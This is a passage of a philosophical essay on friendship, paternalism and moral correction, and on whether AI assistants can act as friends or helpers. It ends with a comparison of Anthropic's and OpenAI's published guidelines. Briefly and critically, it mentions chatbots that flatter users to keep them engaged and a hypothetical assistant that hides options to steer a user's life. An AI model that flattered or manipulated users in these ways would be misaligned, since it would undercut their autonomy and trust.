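People who are this open to each other can also lead each other astray. In *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000), Cocking and Kennett discuss the Australian film *Death in Brunswick*, in which a cook named Carl accidentally kills a man he works with and begs his friend Dave to help him get rid of the body. Dave is appalled, but he helps. Cocking and Kennett think he acts as a good friend, whatever morality requires of him. If they are right, someone can be a good friend without being a good moral influence.

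Aristotle would disagree, since he thought good friends neither ask for shameful favors nor do them. He could say that Carl and Dave have an inferior sort of friendship. But Dave takes a serious risk for Carl with nothing to gain, and it would be odd to call him less of a friend than someone who wished Carl well but didn't help. It seems more accurate to say that Dave shows real friendship and does something wrong.

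Even so, Cocking and Kennett's account does not give friends a reason to keep their moral opinions to themselves. Someone who lets a friend influence her taste in ballet and joke about her character will also be open to the friend's view of how she treats her sister, and it would be strange for a friendship to forbid only that subject. The account describes how friends influence each other, but it does not settle what they should do with that influence. If Marta's friend realized that she had picked up some of her scorn for family life from him, he could hardly dismiss this by saying that it is what friends do.

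The account does give someone who wants to improve a friend reason to be modest. Friends influence each other, so a friend who sets out to correct Marta's priorities may have absorbed them himself over the years. He may also be less objective about her than he thinks, because he has learned to see her partly as she sees herself.

### Does closeness make paternalism more acceptable?

Kant, Ebels-Duggan, and Cocking and Kennett mostly discuss what friends say and do together. Some friends go further and interfere. Tsai gives everyday examples in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*. A man hides his friend's cigarettes. A woman throws away a credit card offer addressed to her partner because she expects the partner to run up debts. Someone swaps the cardigan in a husband's suitcase for a blazer just before he leaves for a job interview. A roommate doesn't mention that an abusive former boyfriend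 came to the door.

A stranger who did any of these things would be acting outrageously. Tsai thinks that in each case the relationship can make the act less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. In his account, people resent paternalism partly because they lose control over their own affairs, and partly because it is insulting to be treated as unable to look after themselves. He thinks the insult matters more between individuals than between a government and its citizens. An official who announces that Americans should save more money offends hardly anyone, but a mother-in-law who says the same thing at dinner is more likely to offend because her remark is about someone at the table.

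Tsai argues that closeness can remove the insult because friends have shown each other their weaknesses. If a smoker has told a friend how often she has tried and failed to quit, the friend who hides her cigarettes is responding to what she confided, and need not think less of her. People value such relationships partly because they can stop being on guard. Friends and couples also share projects, such as bringing up children, which give each of them some say in what the other does.

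He sets limits on this. Young adults often experience even loving help from their parents as a threat to their independence. If one friend is always the rescuer, the two may stop being equals. He admits he has no formula for weighing concern against respect, and calls that weighing an art.

Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, reject the whole idea. They consider six reasons for thinking that paternalism is less wrong between people who are close, and answer each of them:

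- Friends have stronger reasons than strangers to promote each other's good. But so do doctors and therapists, and friends may also have a stronger duty to respect each other's choices. People might be angrier with a partner who signed them up for a gym than with a doctor who did it.
- Friends share projects. But someone who interferes for the sake of the project is not being paternalistic, and if he interferes for the other person's sake, the project seems to make no difference. Bengtson and Midtgaard imagine a volunteer who clears plastic from turtles' habitats and has a drinking problem. They think it equally bad to keep her drinking companions' messages from her whether one is her fellow volunteer and close friend or a mere acquaintance.
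- Friends trust each other with their weaknesses. But part of what they trust each other to do may be not to interfere.
- Friends know more about each other. But a therapist may know more still, and so might a stranger with a good enough algorithm. Closeness can also cloud judgment, and more is at stake if the friend gets it wrong.
- Interference may express less contempt when it comes from a friend. But the message depends on more than closeness. A husband who contrives to reduce his wife's working hours may convey that women belong at home, even if he is only afraid that she will burn out.
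- A friend may be helping someone live by her deeper commitments when he overrides a passing choice. But people also want the last word about their own lives, and Bengtson and Midtgaard see no reason why this should matter less among friends.

Bengtson and Midtgaard's most persuasive case concerns a woman who keeps falling for men who break her heart. She talks about it openly with a close friend, who one day intercepts a message from the latest of them. In the reply they imagine, the woman says she knows she makes a mess of these things and is grateful for the support, but it is her love life, and she asks how her friend dares to meddle in it. Her anger seems justified, even though the friendship has all the trust and shared knowledge that Tsai could ask for.

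They also explain why so many people think otherwise. When a wife hides the sweets from her husband, we tend to assume that he has agreed to something like this. If the woman in their example had once said that she wished her friend would stop her before she got in too deep, intercepting the message would look quite different, but because of her permission rather than their closeness. In other cases people confuse acting for a joint project with acting for someone's own good. Or they notice that making partners responsible for each other is convenient, as it would be in a village where many people drink too much.

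Some of their replies work better than others. They point out that therapists also have strong reasons to help, but this shows only that friendship is not the one relationship that matters, which Tsai could accept. They also attribute to him the view that paternalism is always less wrong between people who are close. Tsai does say that the case for intervening gets stronger as people get closer, but he also says that friends can be wrongfully paternalistic toward each other.

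The remaining disagreement is mostly about permission. Tsai doubts that friends consent to interference, since people often drift into friendship without agreeing to anything, like two colleagues who take the same bus home. But he also says that particular friends develop their own understandings about what each may do. Two people who have hidden each other's cigarettes for years, and laughed about it, have such an understanding. Bengtson and Midtgaard could call it consent and Tsai could call it part of the friendship, but they would agree that the cigarettes may be hidden and that affection alone would not be enough to permit it.

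### Offering, pressing and overriding

The woman whose message was intercepted was glad to talk about her love life with her friend, and would have put up with some blunt remarks. She objected to having a decision taken from her. A helper with a moral view about someone else's life can offer it, press it, or act on it against that person's will, and each of these needs more justification than the one before.

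Offering a view means stating it with reasons and leaving the other person to judge. Marta's friend might say that it seems unfair to leave her sister alone with their father, ask whether he has misunderstood the situation, and then turn to the visa. Kant would call this a duty of love. Ebels-Duggan's friend can do it while still presuming that Marta has her reasons. Bengtson and Midtgaard have no grounds to object, because it doesn't bypass anyone's judgment.

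Tsai is more cautious because he thinks even advice can be paternalistic, depending on its subject, wording, and timing, the relationship, and how much the adviser knows. Marta might not forgive a remark about her father on the morning of her visa interview, even if she would take it well on a long walk.

A friend can stay silent about a fault without approving of it. In *Love In Spite Of*, Matthes describes an uncle who is thoughtful and lovable but also racist, and proud of it. His niece can still love him in spite of his racism, which for Matthes means that she repudiates it and refuses to count it among her reasons for loving him. She does not have to try to reform him. Matthes limits this to moral failings. He thinks people who love someone with a disability should embrace the disability if she considers it part of who she is, even if they believe it is bad for her. A helper therefore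 needs to be sure that what he wants to change in someone is a fault, and not just a way of being that he would find hard himself.

Pressing begins when the friend carries on after Marta has answered. He brings up her father in every conversation, asks her old teacher to have a word with her, or becomes cooler toward her. The decision is still hers, but he has made it harder for her to disagree with him. This can be right if the stakes are high and she has not taken in what he said. If she has heard him out and given a considered reply, he is no longer telling her anything new, and he is close to treating her as a child who will eventually give in.

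Declining to help is different from pressing. Kant allows a helper to refuse, and a friend who thinks the move is wrong can say that he would rather not work on it. Marta can still pay an agent. But he is pressing her if he offers to fill in the forms on the condition that she promises to come home every month.

Overriding her would mean hiding the firm's letter or telling the firm that she has withdrawn. Tiberius's four conditions for overriding someone's values would rule this out unless the move would truly harm Marta. Wanting to make her a better person is an especially poor excuse for it, and Kant's argument about perfection is much stronger here than it was against friendly criticism. A woman who stays at home because a letter never reached her is no more devoted to her father than she was the day before. She may grow fond of looking after him, but that will be her own achievement,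 and the friend could not have known it would happen. Friends do sometimes have to act against a person's will, by taking a drunk person's car keys or calling an ambulance for someone who says she does not need it. They do this to keep people alive, and no one expects it to improve their character.

A character friend can therefore want Marta to become a better daughter, and can tell her so. If she listens, thinks it over and still books the flight, he has done about as much for her character as a friend can. He can still help her find a flat and offer to look in on her father.

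## Whether an AI can be either kind of helper

Marta could also take her request to an AI assistant. It would list the visa documents and compare flats within a minute, and it might ask who will be with her father after she leaves. Some people want more from a chatbot. The San Francisco company Luka advertises its chatbot, Replika, as an "empathetic friend", and *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) gives an estimate of 25 million users. One user says in a testimonial that he loves his Replika "like she was human".

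An AI system might fail as a friend and still be a good helper of one kind or the other. This is easy to overlook because friends usually give help and company together.

### Tiberius on chatbots as friends

*Artificially Yours* (Tiberius, 2026) considers what people can get from relationships with chatbots. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Tiberius describes ideal friends as people who are close, enjoy doing things together and each care about the other for the other's sake. Chatbots cannot care about anyone, at least with current technology, so they cannot be ideal friends. But many human friendships are not ideal either, and people still gain from them. Chatbots can be fun to talk to and can give helpful advice, and some people learn from them how to talk better with their human friends.

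According to *Artificially yours…*, a review in Open Forum by the philosopher Charles Barbour, Tiberius thinks Aristotle was too strict in requiring friends to love each other purely for who they are. Asking a friend to help you move house doesn't spoil the friendship. The criticism is a little unfair to Aristotle, whose character friends also enjoy each other's company and do each other favors. Tiberius thinks friendship combines several values: people enjoy their friends, become who they are partly through them, and value the friendship for its own sake. She thinks machines can supply some of each value, but that something essential can come only from another human being.

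She also distinguishes being loved from feeling loved. On her theory of well-being, a man who values being loved does not fulfill that value by believing that his chatbot loves him, however happy he feels. But if he wants company in the evenings and knows he is talking to a chatbot, he may be getting what he values.

Barbour reports that Tiberius doesn't think machine consciousness would make much difference, because it would be so alien to ours that mutual care would almost certainly be impossible. That seems too confident. Dogs have very different minds from ours, yet Lott and Hasselberger, who are strict about chatbots, accept that people can be friends with animals.

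### Does the chatbot care?

Character friends wish each other well for the other's own sake. The philosopher Grace Helton (2026) thinks every friendship requires something similar. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, she proposes that two individuals are friends only if they care about each other for the other's sake and this care disposes each to look after the other. She grants that a chatbot can do some of the looking after, since its reassuring words may comfort someone. But she denies that it cares, because it has no consciousness, passions or rich view of what matters.

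A reader asked Helton how she could be sure that language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no desires. Replying to the comments, she compared them to the human visual system, which also learns and makes predictions in complex ways, though we don't say that it wants anything. The comparison is limited, because a visual system does not hold conversations or make plans. Kirkus Reviews' *Artificially Yours* reports that Tiberius accepts that machines can have goals, as a chess program has the goal of winning, but thinks that today's chatbots have no experiences. Much therefore depends on whether having someone's good as a goal is enough to count as caring about that person.

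Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, argue that we can. They define friendship as a relationship in which both parties have positive intentions toward each other and find a clear majority of their interactions rewarding. This definition doesn't require any particular feelings. People with depersonalization disorder cannot feel affection, but they understand the value of their friendships and act to maintain them. A stoic friend may help someone through grief better than one who is overcome by emotion. Munn and Weijers think developers could program an AI system to take its user's well-being as a goal, and that we could then be surer of its intentions than we ever are of another person's.

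Their examples do show that a friend need not feel much at a given moment. But a woman with depersonalization disorder still has a life in which her friends matter to her, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has anything comparable. Developers can also be mistaken about what a chatbot will pursue, because they train it on an enormous amount of text and then adjust its behavior with feedback, rather than writing intentions into it directly.

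On this definition, a man and his barber are friends if they wish each other well and enjoy their chats. Munn and Weijers would accept that, because they think philosophers have paid too much attention to virtue friendship, which few people achieve. They defend a similarly flexible conception in a later chapter, *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), where they point out that chatbots can make people feel emotionally supported. If they are right, an AI system can be a friend in an everyday sense, but they don't try to show that it can be a character friend.

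John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of technology, argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that robots can plausibly be virtue friends. He explained why in an earlier essay for IEET, an institute for technology ethics. He wrote that we have no access to anyone's inner life, so we can judge whether a human friend shares our values or is sincere only from the friend's performance. If a robot performed as well, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He doubts that this would involve deception and points out that human friends betray and manipulate each other too.

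Lott and Hasselberger describe a case that helps answer him, although they use it for a different purpose. A heartless veterinarian gives animals excellent care, but only for the money, and would just as soon harm them if that paid better. If you learned that an old friend had always regarded you the way the veterinarian regards the animals, you would stop thinking of her as a friend, even though her behavior had been faultless. Her behavior was evidence that she cared, but it misled you. Such evidence is usually good with other people, partly because they have bodies and brains like ours and grew up needing other people as we did. A chatbot has learned to write like people who care, so its kind words are weaker evidence that it cares.

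### Can anyone care about a chatbot for its own sake?

Most of this debate is about whether machines can be friends to us. Lott and Hasselberger ask whether we can be friends to them, and argue that we cannot:

1. Being someone's friend involves caring about her good for her own sake.
2. This makes sense only if she has a good of her own, which does not depend on anyone else's purposes.
3. A chatbot is an artifact, and what counts as its working well depends on what people want it for.
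4. So nobody who understands what a chatbot is can be its friend.

They explain the second step by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because people want to drive it. Cyanide is bad for a camel whether or not anyone wants to ride it, because it harms the heart and lungs that keep the camel alive. A collector may love a car for its lines or its history, but it would be very odd to say that he maintains it for the car's sake. Aristotle made much the same point about wishing wine well.

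Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot's character is a tool designed to serve a purpose, just as its software is. They are answering the objection that people who love a chatbot love the character it presents and give little thought to the software. Their example is an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practice on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the program would be broken, although the character would seem to be doing better. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in 2023, one user wrote that it was "like losing a best friend". Most complaints were about what users had lost, and few users worried that their Replikas were suffering.

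The argument relies too much on what a thing was made for. People have bred dogs for centuries to be good companions, and Lott and Hasselberger agree that a dog has a good of its own. They would reply that a dog is alive and a chatbot is not. But then the argument depends mainly on the chatbot's lack of a life of its own, and much less on its makers' purposes. If a future AI system had experiences that could go well or badly for it, the fact that a company designed it would not show that nobody could care about it for its own sake. Lott and Hasselberger limit their claim to existing systems, and Helton says that she presumes language models have no interests of their own. On that presumption, which many people share, neither a person nor a language model can care about the other for the other's own sake.

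### Sharing a life with an unequal

Marta could share discussion and thought with an assistant every evening for a year, as Aristotle's friends do with each other, but only she would have a day to talk about. Kai Yi Ng, whose essay *The Asymmetrical Friend* (2025) came second in an Oxford competition, gives the example of sending a friend a funny video. Much of the pleasure comes from knowing the friend well enough to be sure she will laugh. An assistant may predict perfectly what Marta will find funny, but Ng thinks there is no one there for Marta to get to know in return.

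Character friends are also roughly equal. In VIII.7 Aristotle allows friendships between unequals, such as a father and a son, if the better of the two receives more love than he gives. But when the gap in virtue, wealth or anything else becomes very wide, the two are no longer friends and don't even expect to be. He says this is clearest with the gods, who surpass human beings in every good thing. A friendship can survive a good deal of inequality, and nobody can say exactly how much, but it can't survive a gap as wide as the one between a human and a god.

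An AI assistant is above Marta in some good things but not in all. It can draw on more immigration law than anyone she knows and write to landlords in their own language, but it has never had a father, and she can close it whenever she likes. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* argues that if AI systems ever became able to care about us, they would be our slaves, and that a master and a slave cannot have a good friendship. Aristotle makes a similar point in VIII.11, where he calls a slave a living tool and says a master can be friends with him as a human being but not as a slave.

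Munn and Weijers reply that very unequal friendships are real and valuable, such as those between people with severe intellectual disabilities and people without them. They add that AI systems will probably soon be at least our equals in knowledge and in understanding emotions. The example is good, but both people in it have lives that can go well or badly, and each can be fond of the other. The prediction may even count against friendship with AI, because if AI systems keep improving after they catch up with us, they move closer to the position of Aristotle's gods.

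Unequal relationships can still be valuable. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out that Confucian ethics greatly values ties between parents and children or elders and juniors without requiring both sides to give equally. On an Epicurean view, a mentor can help someone live well without getting as much back. Danaher suggests in his essay for IEET that machines could also make human relationships more equal. If a robot helped care for Marta's father, he would depend less on his daughters, and they might find it easier to be friends with him.

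### A character to admire

Character friends love each other's good character. An assistant can seem to have one, since it may be patient and polite for months, though patience is less impressive in something that never gets tired. Ng thinks that we can appreciate how well an assistant functions, but that it has no character for us to admire. That may go too far, because an assistant's steady tendency to tell the truth is at least something like honesty. But in II.4, Aristotle says that a virtuous person chooses virtuous acts for their own sake and does them from a firm and unchanging character. Whether an assistant chooses anything for its own sake is as disputed as whether it cares. Its character also isn't very firm, because its maker can change it overnight, as Replika's users discovered.

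An AI assistant shares conversation with Marta and has something like a character, but it lacks the mutual care that makes two people character friends.

### What is left of character friendship

In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that trying to be friends with a chatbot is bad for a person in itself, because friendship is one of the most valuable things human beings are capable of and the attempt is bound to fail, like seeking knowledge through pseudoscience. Helton allows that the benefits may outweigh this harm, for instance if the chatbot relieves terrible loneliness. The philosopher Luke Roelofs objected in the comments that blocking a capacity isn't always bad. Someone who ties their own legs together for a comedy act can't walk, but is doing what they want to do. A lonely person who knows that a chatbot is not a friend, and talks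 to it as if it were, may be in the same position.

Helton's argument does not apply to people who use a chatbot as a tool, for example to practice Russian or design a website. Marta can ask a chatbot for advice without trying to befriend it, but some of what a character friend gives her depends on the friendship.

Character friends, in Aristotle's account, improve each other, and much of that improvement comes from looking after each other. Lott and Hasselberger argue that caring for a friend takes patience, forgiveness and generosity, and that people strengthen these virtues by using them. A chatbot needs nothing from Marta, so talking to it gives her no practice in them. If she spent her evenings with her sister, she would sometimes have to listen while tired or apologize for being wrong.

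Without mutuality, correction also becomes one-sided. Aristotle describes friends correcting each other, but an assistant would be instructing Marta as an unequal whom she cannot improve in return. It could tell her, perhaps rightly, that she never asks how her sister is coping. If a friend said this, Marta could answer that he has hardly called his own brother since Christmas, and both of them might do better. If the assistant has a mistaken view of what a good daughter owes her father, Marta can argue with it, and it may give way for the rest of the conversation, but any lasting change is up to the company that trains it.

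People learn from instruction. Aristotle thought children needed a great deal of it, and that adults needed good laws. But an adult can reasonably ask what entitles an instructor to teach her how to live. Marta accepts criticism from an old friend partly because she has seen how he lives and has criticized him too, whereas an assistant has no life of its own for her to judge it by.

An AI can still help someone deliberate. It can ask Marta who will be with her father on weekdays just as well as a friend can. Marta may even answer more honestly, because some people find it easier to admit things to a machine. Munn and Weijers mention early work on chatbots for survivors of sexual abuse, who may find a person more intimidating to talk to than a chatbot.

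### What Tiberius asks of a helper

Value-fulfillment helping loses less than character friendship does when the helper is an AI system. A helper can work out how Marta could succeed by her own values even if she does not care about the helper. The helper may not need to care about her either, since the heartless veterinarian cured his animals. But he would have harmed them for more money, so an AI helper that does not care about Marta needs something else to keep it working for her good.

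Tiberius's conditions for overriding someone's values also call for trust, intimacy, skill, intertwined lives and knowledge, and AI assistants do unevenly on these.

AI assistants are strongest in skill, where they resemble a therapist more than a friend. An assistant can ask a hard question gently, rephrase it if Marta bristles, and continue for as long as she likes. It also knows a lot about what people in general care about and tend to regret.

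The AI knows Marta mostly through what she tells it. If she writes to it every night, it may have recorded more of her private thoughts than any friend has heard. But she may not mention that she sleeps badly after her sister's phone calls, because she has never wondered why. A friend staying for the weekend would see her face when the phone rang. Some systems try to detect emotion from a person's voice or face, but Lott and Hasselberger note that these systems sort feelings into fixed categories, often based on disputed theories.

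The intimacy is also one-sided, because Marta may confide in the assistant but it has no weaknesses of its own to confide. Ng thinks trust between people means so much because both have something to lose, such as a reputation. Marta might still trust the assistant for its record of being right, as she trusts a good map. That record is enough reason to believe what it says about visas, but a weaker reason to let it challenge what she lives for.

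Marta and the assistant do not share a life at all. If Marta moves abroad, her friend will miss her, and she may call him from there in tears. Unlike the assistant, he has to live with the results of his advice. This can bias him toward her staying, but it also gives him a reason to be careful and to help if the move goes badly.

An assistant is therefore in a poor position to override anyone's values. It should not leave the best flats off Marta's list in the hope that she gives up the move. But Tiberius's conditions are less strict for mild kinds of help, so an assistant can ask Marta whether she would miss her visits to her father and point out that two of her aims conflict.

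### One side of the story

Anyone who relies on Marta's description to advise her hears only her side. She may sincerely write that her sister is happy to look after their father when she isn't. A friend who knows the family might have heard otherwise, or could find out. An assistant cannot call the sister, and unless Marta mentions a quarrel, it has no reason to suspect one.

This causes more trouble for the character model. To judge whether Marta is treating her family fairly, a helper needs to know what her sister has agreed to, what her sister has given up and how ill their father is, and Marta is a biased witness on all three. A value-fulfillment helper mostly needs to know what matters to Marta. She can be wrong about that too, but nobody has better evidence. Either kind of helper can reduce the problem by asking Marta how her sister would respond to the conversation if she read it.

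### The company behind the assistant

Tiberius warns that people may spend more time with chatbots than is good for them because chatbots are agreeable and flattering. Barbour, in Open Forum, blames the market, since the companies that make chatbots want people to keep using them. A company that earns more when Marta comes back every evening has some reason to keep the conversations pleasant, even when she needs to hear something she won't like.

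Some commercial interests work in her favor. If the assistant made a mistake with her visa, she would probably stop paying for it. People pay for premium chatbots year after year, which Munn and Weijers reasonably treat as evidence that users find the conversations rewarding, but people also keep paying for things that do them no good.

Flattery is especially easy to mistake for value-fulfillment helping, because agreeing with whatever Marta says she values looks much like respecting her values. Marta might not be able to tell the difference in a short conversation. She could tell over a longer period, because a real value-fulfillment helper would at some point mention a conflict she had overlooked or ask whether she was enjoying the success she had worked for. An assistant with firm views about good character is harder to confuse with a flatterer, which is an advantage of the character model.

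### One view of character for everyone

The character model has a larger disadvantage when a company applies it to hundreds of millions of people. A friend who thinks family should come before career influences a few people, and Marta has other friends who disagree with him. If a popular assistant took the same view, it would push everyone who asked about moving abroad in the same direction. Most might benefit, but the assistant would also make the same mistakes everywhere. People with unusual lives, such as a monk or a woman with good reasons to avoid her father, would face the same doubts each time they asked for help.

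In Aristotle's account, friends choose each other, and each takes on the traits he approves of in the other. An assistant's users have not chosen its idea of a good person, and may not know who did. Few people would object if an assistant encouraged hundreds of millions of users in an uncontroversial virtue, such as keeping promises. Users' lack of choice is a stronger objection when thoughtful people disagree, as they do about how much a grown woman owes her parents.

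Value-fulfillment helping is not neutral either, because someone has to decide which values an assistant may safely assume in people it knows little about, and when a person's values conflict badly enough to mention. But the assistant's advice varies with the person, so it can misjudge one of Marta's values without making the same mistake about everyone else.

### Candor without a friendship to lose

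Tiberius's friends often keep quiet so as not to lose the other person's trust. An assistant has no friendship to lose. If Marta closes the window in anger, she hurts nobody's feelings and won't have to face the assistant later. An assistant also has no past with the person it is helping. Liam would suspect his mother's motives if she criticized his fiancé, but he would not have the same reason to suspect an assistant.

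However, Marta can ignore an assistant more easily than a friend, because she can start a new conversation and not mention her father. Tiberius values what she calls the "friction" of friendship, because people become more tolerant and compassionate by putting up with difficult friends, and she worries about young people who get used to companions they can switch off. Criticism from a friend also carries weight because he risks something by offering it, as a friend of twenty years would if he told Marta that she was being unfair to her sister.

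### Knowing many ways of living

Tiberius's first idea for Joe, the gay evangelical Christian, was that he try a different church, but this suited her beliefs better than his. An assistant has no church to defend or recommend. Its training text includes accounts by gay Christians who left their churches, stayed and were content, stayed and regretted it, or found a congregation that accepted them. Few of Joe's friends could tell him about all of these experiences.

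That text is not a fair sample of how people live, since people who write about their lives differ from those who do not. Knowing about many other people's choices would also not show the assistant which one suits Joe. It would still have to ask how much romance matters to him and whether he could ever stop believing in damnation, but it could ask without already having an answer in mind. If Joe wanted to try another church, the assistant could tell him where the nearest ones were, though he might still want a friend to go with him on the first Sunday.

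## How AI assistants are designed to treat users' values

How an assistant answers Joe or Marta depends largely on how its developers trained it. Philosophers proposed rules for such assistants before chatbots could converse well, and the largest AI companies now publish their own. These rules differ on whose standard determines what benefits the user, on what grounds the assistant may question the user's values, and whether it should try to make the user a better person.

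### Two early proposals

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a program that would advise people by their own moral criteria. A user would tell it her principles, and it would gather the relevant facts, apply those principles and recommend what to do. For example, it might investigate every farm for someone who wants to buy food that causes little suffering to animals but cannot check them all herself.

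Giubilini and Savulescu based the advisor on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, is impartial and never contradicts himself. Some philosophers have defined right and wrong by what such a judge would approve of. The advisor would be as knowledgeable and consistent as a machine can be, but it would apply the user's principles. It could therefore tell the user that she has her facts wrong, or that two of her judgments conflict.

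This resembles value-fulfillment helping, although the advisor deals with moral choice rather than well-being. The advisor also relies more on what users say about themselves. If Marta told it that her career comes first, it would apply that ranking, whereas Tiberius's helper would also consider how she feels after her sister's phone calls.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that people who used such an advisor would have little thinking left to do, so their decisions might improve without their getting better at deciding. Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, named after Socrates, who taught mainly by asking questions. It would ask users what they mean by a word, supply facts, point out gaps in their arguments and remind them of common biases, but leave the conclusion to them.

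The Socratic assistant aims to improve people, but only as moral reasoners. Aristotle would have thought this incomplete, because he distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which serves bad goals as well as good ones. After an hour of questions, the contented Marta, who has thought about her father and feels little for him, might come away with only a better argument for leaving.

An assistant's questions also influence people. Asking Marta who will be with her father on weekdays directs her attention to him, while asking where she wants to be in ten years directs it to her career. Designers have to decide which questions the assistant asks, so they have some effect on the answers people reach even if they supply none.

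### Starting from a list of goods

In *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026), Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist who studies well-being at Harvard, and his colleague Jonathan Teubner start from what is good for people in general. They define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the community and surroundings she lives in. They concentrate on happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships, which they consider worth having for themselves, and on financial security, which they consider a means to the other five. They want developers to train language models to direct people toward all six.

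VanderWeele and Teubner defend their list partly by saying that people in nearly every culture value the things on it, which makes it closer to Tiberius's theory than it looks. But Tiberius's helper makes exceptions for unusual people, while VanderWeele and Teubner think relationships are part of human flourishing, so even a contented hermit would be missing something.

The list includes character in its own right, as a character friend would want. VanderWeele's questionnaire on flourishing has two questions about character, one on whether people always act to promote good, even in difficult situations, and one on whether they can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. The contented Marta would do well on the second, since she has spent twenty years working patiently for her standing.

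Most of what VanderWeele and Teubner recommend, however, has little to do with correcting anyone's character:

- An assistant should often send people to friends, parents, teachers, counselors or priests, even when it has a useful answer of its own.
- It should remind users that it is not human, and ask them from time to time whether they would be better off doing something else.
- Developers should stop making chatbots that serve as companions.

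The recommendations mostly leave it to users to ask themselves what sort of person they are becoming, which they should do regularly. An assistant built to follow them would probably tell Marta to talk to her sister before it told her anything about being a good daughter.

The recommendation about companion chatbots goes much further. VanderWeele and Teubner think these chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while but leave users with less time and motivation to meet other people, and with unrealistic expectations of them. They add that this could also harm people who never use a chatbot, by leaving them fewer people to befriend. They admit that researchers still need to measure the long-term effects. Tiberius's theory gives a man who knowingly wants a chatbot's company in the evenings a stronger claim to keep it than their view does.

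### Scoring answers by how well people would flourish

VanderWeele and Teubner also want developers to test models against measures of flourishing, and cite the Flourishing AI Benchmark as an early attempt. Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues published it in 2025 for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organizations. VanderWeele discloses that he has received consulting fees from Gloo and that Harvard earns revenue from a license agreement with the company.

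The benchmark has 1,229 questions and covers the same six areas plus faith and spirituality. Some questions have a correct answer, while others are open-ended and have their replies graded by language models. These judges also consider areas other than the question's main one, so a model can gain or lose points for how its financial advice would affect a family.

Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven scores using a geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the seventh root. This penalizes a model for doing very badly in one area. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 59.

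The first round of tests covered 28 models available in 2025, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

How to interpret a low score also depends on the model of helping. An assistant that never mentions prayer to a user who hasn't brought up religion might lose points for faith. If faith is good for everyone, the assistant has left out something important. A value-fulfillment helper would first want to know whether the user is religious. The geometric mean makes this disagreement matter more, because high scores on health and money cannot easily make up for a low score on faith.

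### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic trains Claude using a long document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to help people, as a very strong default, "on their own terms and from their own perspective". It also asks Claude to respect choices Claude would not make and to take people's projects seriously, however mundane or odd they are. This is close to Kyla Ebels-Duggan's advice to presume that a friend's ends are good. If Claude followed this guidance, it would start on Marta's visa without asking her to justify the move.

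Anthropic also asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being, because technology can easily serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. It considers reliance on Claude healthy if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. But if she has said she wants to get better at programming, Claude should consider whether writing the code for her really helps. Tiberius would reason in much the same way, since the objection to writing the code comes from the user's own values.

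In other passages, Anthropic tells Claude to draw on a standard that does not come from the user, namely what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. By that standard, flattery, manipulation and encouraging someone's isolation are bad for people, while honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting a person's growth show care. A character friend would agree. But Anthropic also calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, and lists lecturing people who didn't ask for it as one way Claude can fail. Claude may support Marta's growth, but Anthropic does not ask it to decide that she needs to grow and then try to change her.

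Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" when it disagrees with someone. If a plan seems mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the person's decision. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. In the terms used earlier for friends, Claude may offer a view but should not press it or override anyone.

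Much of the constitution is about virtue, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. But the character in question is Claude's, so the emphasis doesn't make the constitution an example of the character model. A helper can be honest, kind and wise without trying to instill those qualities in other people. Aristotle thought that friends take on the traits they approve of in each other. If the same happens with assistants, Claude's character could affect its users' characters even if nobody intended it to.

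### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. It also said it had to protect itself from legal and reputational harm.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five basic values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to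 them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That description also fits Tiberius's model. Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Model Spec and thinks they are similar in philosophy and in practice.

In a passage on paternalism that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. One is for a model to only follow instructions literally or try to win immediate approval, which makes it least useful when people have failed to foresee something. The other is for it to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with its own.

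OpenAI's solution is for GPT to consider how users might respond if they had relevant information, noticed consequences they had overlooked, or had time to think. They might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". GPT can then raise the point and help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

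This comes closer to value-fulfillment helping than anything in the other designs. The reason for questioning the email is something the user would care about, and "deeper commitments" are much like Tiberius's core values. OpenAI also accepts what she calls the informational problem, that a helper may be wrong about what another person would value after reflection, so it has GPT ask. Mowshowitz puts the position more bluntly, as warning people that they are being idiots but letting them.

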